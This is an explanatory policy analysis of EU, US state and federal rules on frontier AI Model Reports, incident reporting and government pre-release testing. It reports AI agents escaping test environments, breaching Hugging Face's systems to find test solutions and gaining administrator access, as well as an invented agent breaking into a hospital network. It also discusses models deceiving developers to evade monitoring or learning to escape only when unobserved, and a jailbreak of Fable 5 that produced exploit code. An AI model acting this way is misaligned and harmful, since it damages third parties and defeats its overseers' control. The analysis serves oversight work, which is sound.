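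The company also has to attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. A score alone can mislead. Suppose the example model completes 20% of the tasks in a hacking test. It may be bad at hacking, it may have refused half the tasks, or the test software may have crashed. Only the transcripts would show which. The difference matters because a model that merely refuses becomes much more dangerous once someone finds a way around the refusals.

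The Model Report then describes the safeguards, their limitations, and the security measures that protect the weights. The company must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It also reports discoveries that change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient architecture or a training method that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

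Finally, the company has to justify the release by explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, who made the decision and how, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are probably the most useful part of the report for a regulator, because the company has to name in advance the facts that would prove it wrong. The example company might argue that its model can't carry out a network intrusion without an expert's help. If a customer later showed that a novice could use the model to do it, the company would struggle to dismiss the finding as irrelevant.

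### Outside evaluators

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

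The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. They need expertise in the risk and enough access to test it properly, which can include access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For a release on 1 August 2027, the evaluators would therefore have to start by 5 July, and a company that needed a public call to find them would have to open it by 7 June. The company includes the evaluators' reports in the Model Report as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings.

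This part of the Code goes beyond the AI Act, which, as CSIS points out, does not mandate third-party evaluation. CSIS describes the requirement as controversial in both Europe and the United States. It is also hard to meet because few organisations can do the evaluations. The Commission has committed to considering, when it enforces the rules, that the field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators need to be, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Until there are more evaluators, companies may be able to rely on the exception for failed searches fairly often.

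### Deadlines, delays and updates

The table gives the latest dates for the example company if it signs the Code and first supplies the model in the EU on 1 August. If a German customer joins the preview on 15 July, the Model Report is due that day.

| Step | Rule | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate training compute | Before the main training run | 31 January 2027 |
| Send the Article 52 notice | Two weeks after the company knows | 14 February |
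| Approve the framework | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before release | 14 March |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval | 19 March |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 1 August |
| Give it the full report after a permitted delay | 15 business days after release | 20 August |
| Update the report | Every six months for the company's most capable models | 1 February 2028 |

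The AI Office receives both documents without redactions, although a company can remove material from the Model Report if national security law requires it. A company can delay the full Model Report by three weeks only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report straight away, with its justification for the release and any discoveries that change the wider risks. During the delay, the AI Office would have the company's conclusions but not the test results behind them, while the public was already using the model.

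A company must update the report when it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a material gain in the model's abilities or when better tests become available. The example company's November 2027 update makes the model better at hacking and gets nearly the same scrutiny as a new model. Because the change is deliberate, the company must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

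The six-monthly update is a fallback for reporting unplanned changes. A company can skip it if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed since the last report, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

### "Similarly safe" models

The Code has a lighter process for a model that is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, because repeating the full process for every minor model would take a lot of work for little benefit. Suppose the example company releases a smaller version with 250 billion active parameters in October 2027. It can treat this version as similarly safe for a given risk if it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the version scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks (apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk), and the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards,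 that would make the version more dangerous.

The company still has to file a Model Report and justify the comparison in it. But it doesn't need outside evaluators or a published summary, and if the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

A chain of such comparisons could gradually raise risk, with each model slightly more capable than the last. The Code seems to prevent this by requiring that the reference model has gone through the full assessment. Models that were on the market before July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. This exception matters less every year, as fewer new systemic-risk models score below those of early 2025.

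### Who has signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) put the number of initial signatories at 26. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It regards the transparency and copyright rules as harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and has to show in some other way that it meets its duties on both. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

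The Commission promises signatories of the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it may count their compliance with the Code in their favour when it sets a fine. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny. But the Code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Only formal European technical standards will create a presumption that a provider has met its duties under the Act, and the Code is a stopgap until those standards exist.

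If the example company had refused to sign the Code, it would still have to notify the Commission by 14 February and meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It would also have to report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. If the company had used no outside evaluators, for instance, it would need to show how it got equally good evidence about the model's risks. The guidelines set no date for this report, but they say non-signatories should expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

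A company that refuses to sign the Code gains some freedom over method and timing, but the Commission will still compare its work with the Code. Meta, which refused, has not promised to write a Model Report but must still produce most of what would go into one.

### Why filing a report is not getting approval

The company never has to wait for an answer before release. The Article 52 notice requires no reply, and the company can submit the Model Report on the day of release, before the AI Office has had time to read it. The company submits its framework earlier, at least in the example, but the Code does not require the AI Office to agree with it before the model is released.

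The AI Office can still influence a release informally. It encourages developers to work closely with its staff during training, so that problems come up before launch. A company that expects to deal with the regulator for years has good reason to take its concerns seriously, although it remains free to release the model.

After reading a report, the AI Office can ask for more test samples and for detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards. It can also ask for records of the company's key decisions about risk. Signatories must keep the detailed descriptions for at least ten years after the model's release.

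Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from any provider, evaluate a model itself and request that the provider add safeguards or recall the model. It can also evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The February notice thus gives the Commission almost six months to decide whether to test the example model before launch, which goes ahead unless the Commission acts.

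The AI Office began using its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the approach before August as very cooperative. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it may learn about things a company left out of its report. By early December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked other companies' systems, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

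### Objections from industry

Companies mainly complain that the Code is a burden that slows innovation. The US administration went further and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Code is a burden, since a full Model Report covers everything from test transcripts to the physical security of the weights, and the company has to keep it current. But companies can refer to documents they have already filed and write one report for several closely related models. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail, so the start-up with no revenue could file a shorter report.

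The complaint is also hard to reconcile with what the large developers already do. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as basically system cards, the safety documents that many developers publish with a new model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes a similar comparison. For a company with a thorough system card, the extra work is mostly the random samples, the outside evaluation and the formal justification.

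Confidentiality is a stronger objection. An unredacted report may reveal a new architecture, weak points in a company's safeguards and its plans for the next six months. Under the Code, companies need to give only a high-level account of future plans. The AI Act obliges the Commission to keep the material confidential, and EU SEND protects it in transit. These measures address deliberate disclosure but do less to prevent theft, and a successful attack on the AI Office could expose the secrets of nearly every leading Western developer at once.

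### How much the public can see

Critics outside industry worry that too little of this information reaches the public. A signatory has to publish a summary of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must describe in general terms the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but the test samples and the detailed justification can stay private. The Code does not specify who judges whether a summary is necessary, so the company will usually decide first.

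Companies can publish more if they want to. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work follows the Code. An account of general practices is useful, but it can't show whether the evidence for a particular model was good enough. For the example release, the public would probably learn more from the report that California requires than from anything the EU makes the company publish.

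The argument for secrecy is that companies will be franker with a regulator than with the public, and that some findings are dangerous to publish. This is persuasive as long as the regulator can judge what it receives, which some critics doubt. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the AI Office. They use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office can't easily tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. The paper also finds that providers focus on evaluating the standard public version of a model. They less consistently evaluate the versions that selected users get through trusted-access programmes, which may pose different biological risks.

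Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office also needs to see the judgments behind the results, such as what a company counts as "safe" and when it decides to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices that would not dictate them. The Code already requires a company to justify its risk criteria and explain its decision to release, so some of this should be in the Model Report. A taxonomy would make the answers easier to compare and let outsiders see them.

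Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs. These teams could see tests that a company ran but left out of its report. They would still have no common test for comparing one lab's model with another's.

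## Reporting internal use and incidents before release

The example company finishes training its model on 1 May 2027 and first lets customers use it on 15 July. For the nearly eleven weeks between, its own staff can use the model to write code, run experiments and look for flaws in the company's software. State law does not count internal use as deployment, so it requires no transparency report during this period, or at any time if the company decides never to release the model.

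A model can do serious harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI called one of them "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. A report published at launch would have come too late to warn anyone about that model.

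### Summaries of internal risk assessments

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule in writing.

New York and Illinois have matching duties. In New York the summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* any other schedule needs that office's agreement. In Illinois they go to the state's emergency management agency, which also seems to have a say over the schedule, although the statute's clumsy wording makes this unclear.

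With three months between summaries, California may not receive the summary of an assessment until after the model is public. If the example company sends its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, an assessment finished on 20 June will be reported by 30 June, but the summary of one finished on 5 July can wait until 30 September, two months after launch.

The duty also depends on the company having made an assessment, and the statutes do not specify how often it must do so. The frontier AI framework partly fills this gap. In it, a large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. The developer must then follow its framework. A company that promised monthly assessments and made none would be breaking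 the law, but promising only "periodic" assessments would leave it much more freedom. Illinois does not require a framework until January 2028, so summaries filed there during 2027 will cover whatever assessments companies make for other reasons.

None of the three laws defines "internal use". The term clearly includes engineers using a model to write code. Whether it includes a company's own safety tests, such as those during which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, is less clear.

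The public will not see the summaries, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws. Other governments may not see them either, although the New York State Senate text lets the state's office pass them to other government bodies. California's statute explicitly permits sharing incident reports and employees' complaints, but does not mention internal-use summaries.

### Models in development under the EU Code

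Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including during development, but the Code has no quarterly summary. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run quick, often automated tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their frameworks. A trigger point can be an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. The example company might test its model after every 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about every 16 days of training.

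The AI Office would learn of these trigger points on 19 March, when it receives the framework, but the company does not have to send it the results as they come in. The Office may receive the results only with the Model Report, unless it asks for them earlier. If the company keeps a model for itself, it could go indefinitely without submitting a Model Report for it.

The February notice still gives the EU one advantage over California, because the AI Office knows that the model exists and can ask about it during training. California has no such notice and may first hear of the model in an internal-use summary.

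### What counts as a critical safety incident

Incident reports are due within days and cover every frontier developer, including those with too little revenue to owe internal-use summaries. The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
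- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before it causes harm, and it does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Stolen weights or loss of control become reportable once they cause a single injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk most naturally means harm on the scale set by the statutes, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

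Requiring harm before a report is due gives developers a clear test and spares small state offices from sorting through trivial reports, but it works badly for stolen weights. A thief could copy the most capable model in the world, and the developer would not have to file an incident report until someone was killed or injured. By then the state could do little about the copies. SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition, which includes weight thefts that damage property, to determine which employees its whistleblower rules protect, but not to determine which incidents developers must report.

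Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, even if they injure no one, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights by a person or by the model itself.

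A company could argue that the addition goes further than the Act, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. But signatories have promised to report such breaches, and the AI Office will presumably hold them to that promise. Companies that have not signed the Code have less guidance. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the Article 55 duty.

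The Code also defines a "near miss" as an event in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company includes data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident it is already reporting, but it does not have to file an incident report for a near miss alone.

### Deadlines and contents

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois gives 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and the report goes to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. New York also gives 72 hours, starting either from that point or from a determination that an incident has occurred, but its statute does not specify which applies if they fall on different days.

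If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it would not cover stolen weights that the thief was about to use for the first time.

The Code's deadlines vary with the type of incident:

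| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Companies have longer to report a death than a security breach, probably because an early warning can still stop a breach from spreading.

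The state reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, why the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms in all three states also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Under the Code, the initial report must also identify the victims and the harm, set out the chain of events, and describe the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident. After that, it has 60 days to file a final report on the root causes.

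Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The chain of events seems the most important detail to add, since officials need it to work out whether the same incident could happen at another company.

### An invented incident

On 10 June 2027, the example company is testing its model's hacking abilities when an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) leaves the test environment and enters a German hospital's network. At 9 a.m. on 11 June, staff learn enough to believe that their model is responsible. They complete their investigation and confirm that the model was responsible at 9 a.m. on 14 June. The hospital spends $2 million restoring its systems, and no patient is harmed.

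The hospital's location does not matter under the state laws, but the company's location might. New York's law requires a link to the state, so it does not cover a model still in testing if all the work happens elsewhere. In the table, the example company has engineers in New York and has signed the EU Code, and no exemption applies. Time is counted from 11 June, and the table also includes some variations on the example.

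| What happens | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach harms no patients | No report | No report | 16 June |
| The breach injures a patient | 26 June | 14 June | 16 June |
| It injures a patient and puts others in immediate danger | 12 June to a suitable authority | 12 June to a suitable authority | 16 June, or 13 June if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
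| Instead, a thief copies the model's weights but has not yet used them | No report | No report | 16 June |
| Instead, the model deceives staff during ordinary work to avoid monitoring | 26 June, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 14 June, on the same condition | No fixed deadline |

Some of these dates could change if the deadline runs from when the company confirmed the incident rather than when it first suspected it. If the company counted from its formal confirmation on 14 June, it might claim that it had until 17 June to report in New York and until 29 June in California. Illinois's wording doesn't allow this, because the company already reasonably believed on 11 June that an incident had occurred, and the Code is similarly strict.

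In the original story, no US state would receive an incident report about the breach, even though the company had lost control of a model that then broke into a hospital. The company could mention the breach in its next internal-use summary, but only if it had assessed the episode as a catastrophic risk and counted testing as internal use.

### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The real incident at Hugging Face was similar. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, gives a timeline. In early July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation got around the restrictions on their test environment and reached the internet. They entered Hugging Face's production systems around 11 July, looking for the solutions to their test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models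 were responsible.

Hugging Face thus disclosed the breach publicly five days before OpenAI did. According to KQED, the day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which it had paused another pre-release model that had escaped its test environment. When KQED reported on the breach, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

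Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, the week the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

On the known facts, OpenAI probably did not owe California an incident report. Nobody has reported an injury, or damage close to $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. The exception for evaluations might not have helped OpenAI, because the test measured whether models could find and exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. But breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception. The agents would have had to mislead OpenAI itself, not just an outside company, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public cannot check OpenAI's internal records, which might settle that question.

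SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have contacted the state directly. But the same definition of a critical safety incident would have applied, and the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review reports from developers.

The EU Code, by contrast, appears to have required OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI has signed the Code, and an intrusion into another company's production systems seems clearly to be a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". If the company first connected its models to the breach on 16 July, its report to the AI Office was due on 21 July, the day of its public announcement. If it already knew on 11 July, the report was due on 16 July. A blog post would not have met the duty, because the report has to go to the AI Office. The duty already applied in July,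 although the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August.

OpenAI may have had reason to report even earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents that had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to their attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations, but the Code makes no exception for a breach that began as a test or affected only the developer's systems. California's law would have required a report on the earlier episode only if it involved deception of the kind the statute describes.

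Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. The legal position is much the same. California required an incident report only if there was an injury, enormous damage or deception of Anthropic itself. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it should have reported any serious breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved.

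### Does the EU's research exemption apply?

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover such testing. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. On this argument, the exclusion was written for activities such as evaluating an unreleased model, so Article 55 cannot require a company to report an incident that occurs during the evaluation.

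The argument is weakest for the Hugging Face breach, because one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had begun a limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June. If that launch included customers in the EU, the model was already on the market there when the July tests took place. It is harder to judge whether the argument holds for the internal model that was also involved.

Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. An agent that accidentally escapes into another company's live systems is in the real world, but its escape doesn't fit the Act's definition of real-world testing well, because the Act defines such testing as something a provider does to gather data about a system's intended purpose.

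A better reply comes from the Act's structure. The Article 52 notice is usually due months before release, so the Act must apply to some unreleased models. An exclusion that removed every duty until launch would make much of Article 52 pointless. The Code's recitals follow this reading and describe risk management as covering development before a model reaches the market. The lawyers could respond that a duty to notify is not a duty to report incidents, and that a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

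The exemption probably doesn't apply to a model that is already on sale, but there is a reasonable chance that it applies to one that never leaves the laboratory. The example company's model is weeks from launch, so its June incident falls between these cases. As a signatory, the company has promised to report serious incidents throughout the model's life, so it should report the hospital breach by 16 June even if it thinks the exemption applies. A company that had not signed could withhold the report and defend that choice in court.

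### Proposals to widen the duty

#### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would remove most of the harm requirement. It grew out of the frontier rules in their earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft did not require actual harm either, but it left out deception and gave developers 15 days to report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The new bill includes deception and cuts the deadline to 72 hours.

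The bill would require a developer to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, or any case where a model deceives its developer outside a test for deception, even if no harm resulted. The duty would apply to every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The example company would have to report the stolen weights by 14 June 2027. It would probably have to report the hospital breach by then too, but the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer might argue that an escape from a test environment doesn't qualify.

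The bill would also require larger developers to register, publish a safety framework and undergo independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, initially for 45 days, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. No US state has a similar power. In exchange, the bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

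If the definition of an incident did not require harm, developers would file many more reports, including some about minor escapes they contained within minutes, and officials would need a way to sort them. Developers might also respond by training models not to attempt escapes where anyone can see. The number of reports would then fall whether the models had stopped attempting escapes or had learned to attempt them only when unobserved. The bill would give officials no power to demand documents after a report, so they would depend on the developer to explain the cause.

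These are reasons to improve the bill's follow-up, but they do not justify waiting for an injury before requiring a report. An escape that harms nobody can reveal the same weakness as one that does, and the developer can still fix it easily. The burden would stay manageable if developers filed a brief notice for escapes that stay within their own systems and a full report when a model reaches anyone else's. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

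#### Disclosing AI's role in building new models

Incident reports cannot reveal a danger that builds up without an incident, such as a company's models doing a growing share of the work of creating their successors. Singer and colleagues list this among the problems that California still has to address, because AI that fully automated AI research could improve itself very quickly. State law does not require companies to report how much of a model's development AI did. If the company's model did most of the research for its successor between May and July 2027, California would learn of it only if the company had assessed the practice as a catastrophic risk.

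DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a disclosure framework in October 2026 that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

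Companies are likely to object that their research methods are among their most valuable secrets, which is a good reason to send the disclosures to a government office instead of publishing them. Measuring how much of a company's research is automated is a harder problem, because a model might write nearly all of the code while people still choose every experiment, or write little code but make the most important decisions. If each company chose its own measure, officials would struggle to tell which company was closest to automating its research.

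## Giving a government access before release

Notices, reports and incident filings depend on what a developer looks for and chooses to disclose, while outside testers can examine the model themselves. Government testers in the United States and Britain often get access before release, but only because developers agree to it.

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by its parent agency, NIST. The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024) describes in *OpenAI and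 Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* as not legally binding, so either company could have withheld its next model without a legal penalty.

CAISI reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated the earlier ones to match the Trump administration's AI policy. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models not yet available to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Officials from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

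Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If the example model refuses to write malware, testing the public version shows only that the safeguards worked on those requests. Testing the unprotected version shows what a criminal could do after getting around them.

The public learns little from this testing. NIST gave the total number of evaluations but did not name the models or describe the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had still not joined the voluntary reviews in June 2026, when the White House pressed it to do so.

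Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, also tests models by agreement. Most of the developers that promised it access at Bletchley Park in 2023 were slow to grant it, but some of them now work with the institute regularly. It was one of the bodies that tried to break the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model's launch in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the institute, the US government, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total on this testing.

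### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US military networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

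The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The NSA knows more than almost anyone about how states break into computer networks, so it can test for things a company would not think of. But it also uses software flaws in its own operations, which gives it a reason to withhold some of what it learns.

The order's benchmark covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order's text. CAISI can test a wider range of national security risks under its own agreements.

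The order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model, so the agency can test a model before launch only if the developer agrees. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, but that is true only of public models, which the agency can test like any other user.

Under the voluntary part of the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let the partners strengthen their defences before attackers can use the model. The Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example of such partners. Under the order, rural hospitals, community banks and local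 utilities are also meant to have access to such models where appropriate.

The text posted by the White House counts the access period back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If the example company gives partners and the public the model together on 1 August 2027, a full 30 days of government access starts on 2 July. If partners get the model on 15 July, it starts on 15 June. The words "up to" make 30 days the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order.

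Early access for partners would probably also bring forward the state transparency report, as a preview for business customers does.

The order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement protects developers less than it seems to, because it establishes only that "this section", section 3, does not authorise a licensing scheme. Section 5 leaves every department's legal powers unchanged and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If the Commerce Department already had the power to restrict a model under another law, the order did not remove that power.

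### The unpublished framework

The administration finalised the framework for these reviews in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It presented a draft to companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from people briefed on those discussions.

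Axios's sources said the framework restricts which employees can use a model during the review. The model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, which brings in more expertise than a single office would have but may leave a company unsure whose agreement it needs.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A nearly finished model is better for testing safeguards because it has the ones users will encounter. However, this means the review starts late. The example company finishes training on 1 May, so its staff could use the model for two months before the government saw it on 2 July. A serious flaw found in the last week of July would leave little time for repairs.

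Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that open models are entirely exempt from the review.

In October, when the framework was still unpublished, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was unknown about it, including which models it covers, who has been able to read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point could matter a great deal to Britain's institute, whose testers would have to wait for the public release if American developers could share their most capable models only with the US government.

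### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the Commerce Department's export controls forced it to withdraw them. The two models share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the defence policy site War on the Rocks. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The requirement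 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The British institute's testers would have lost access in any case, because they are foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls to check nationality. A company with such controls could at least keep its American customers if it received a similar letter.

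Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

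Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The Commerce Department's public defence was much vaguer. After the department partly relaxed the restrictions, its spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The government may have had evidence it could not publish. On the public evidence, though, the jailbreak looks too minor to justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

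Part of the difficulty was that nobody had an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

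According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. With a shared scale, the government could still have disagreed, but officials would have had to say which score they disputed.

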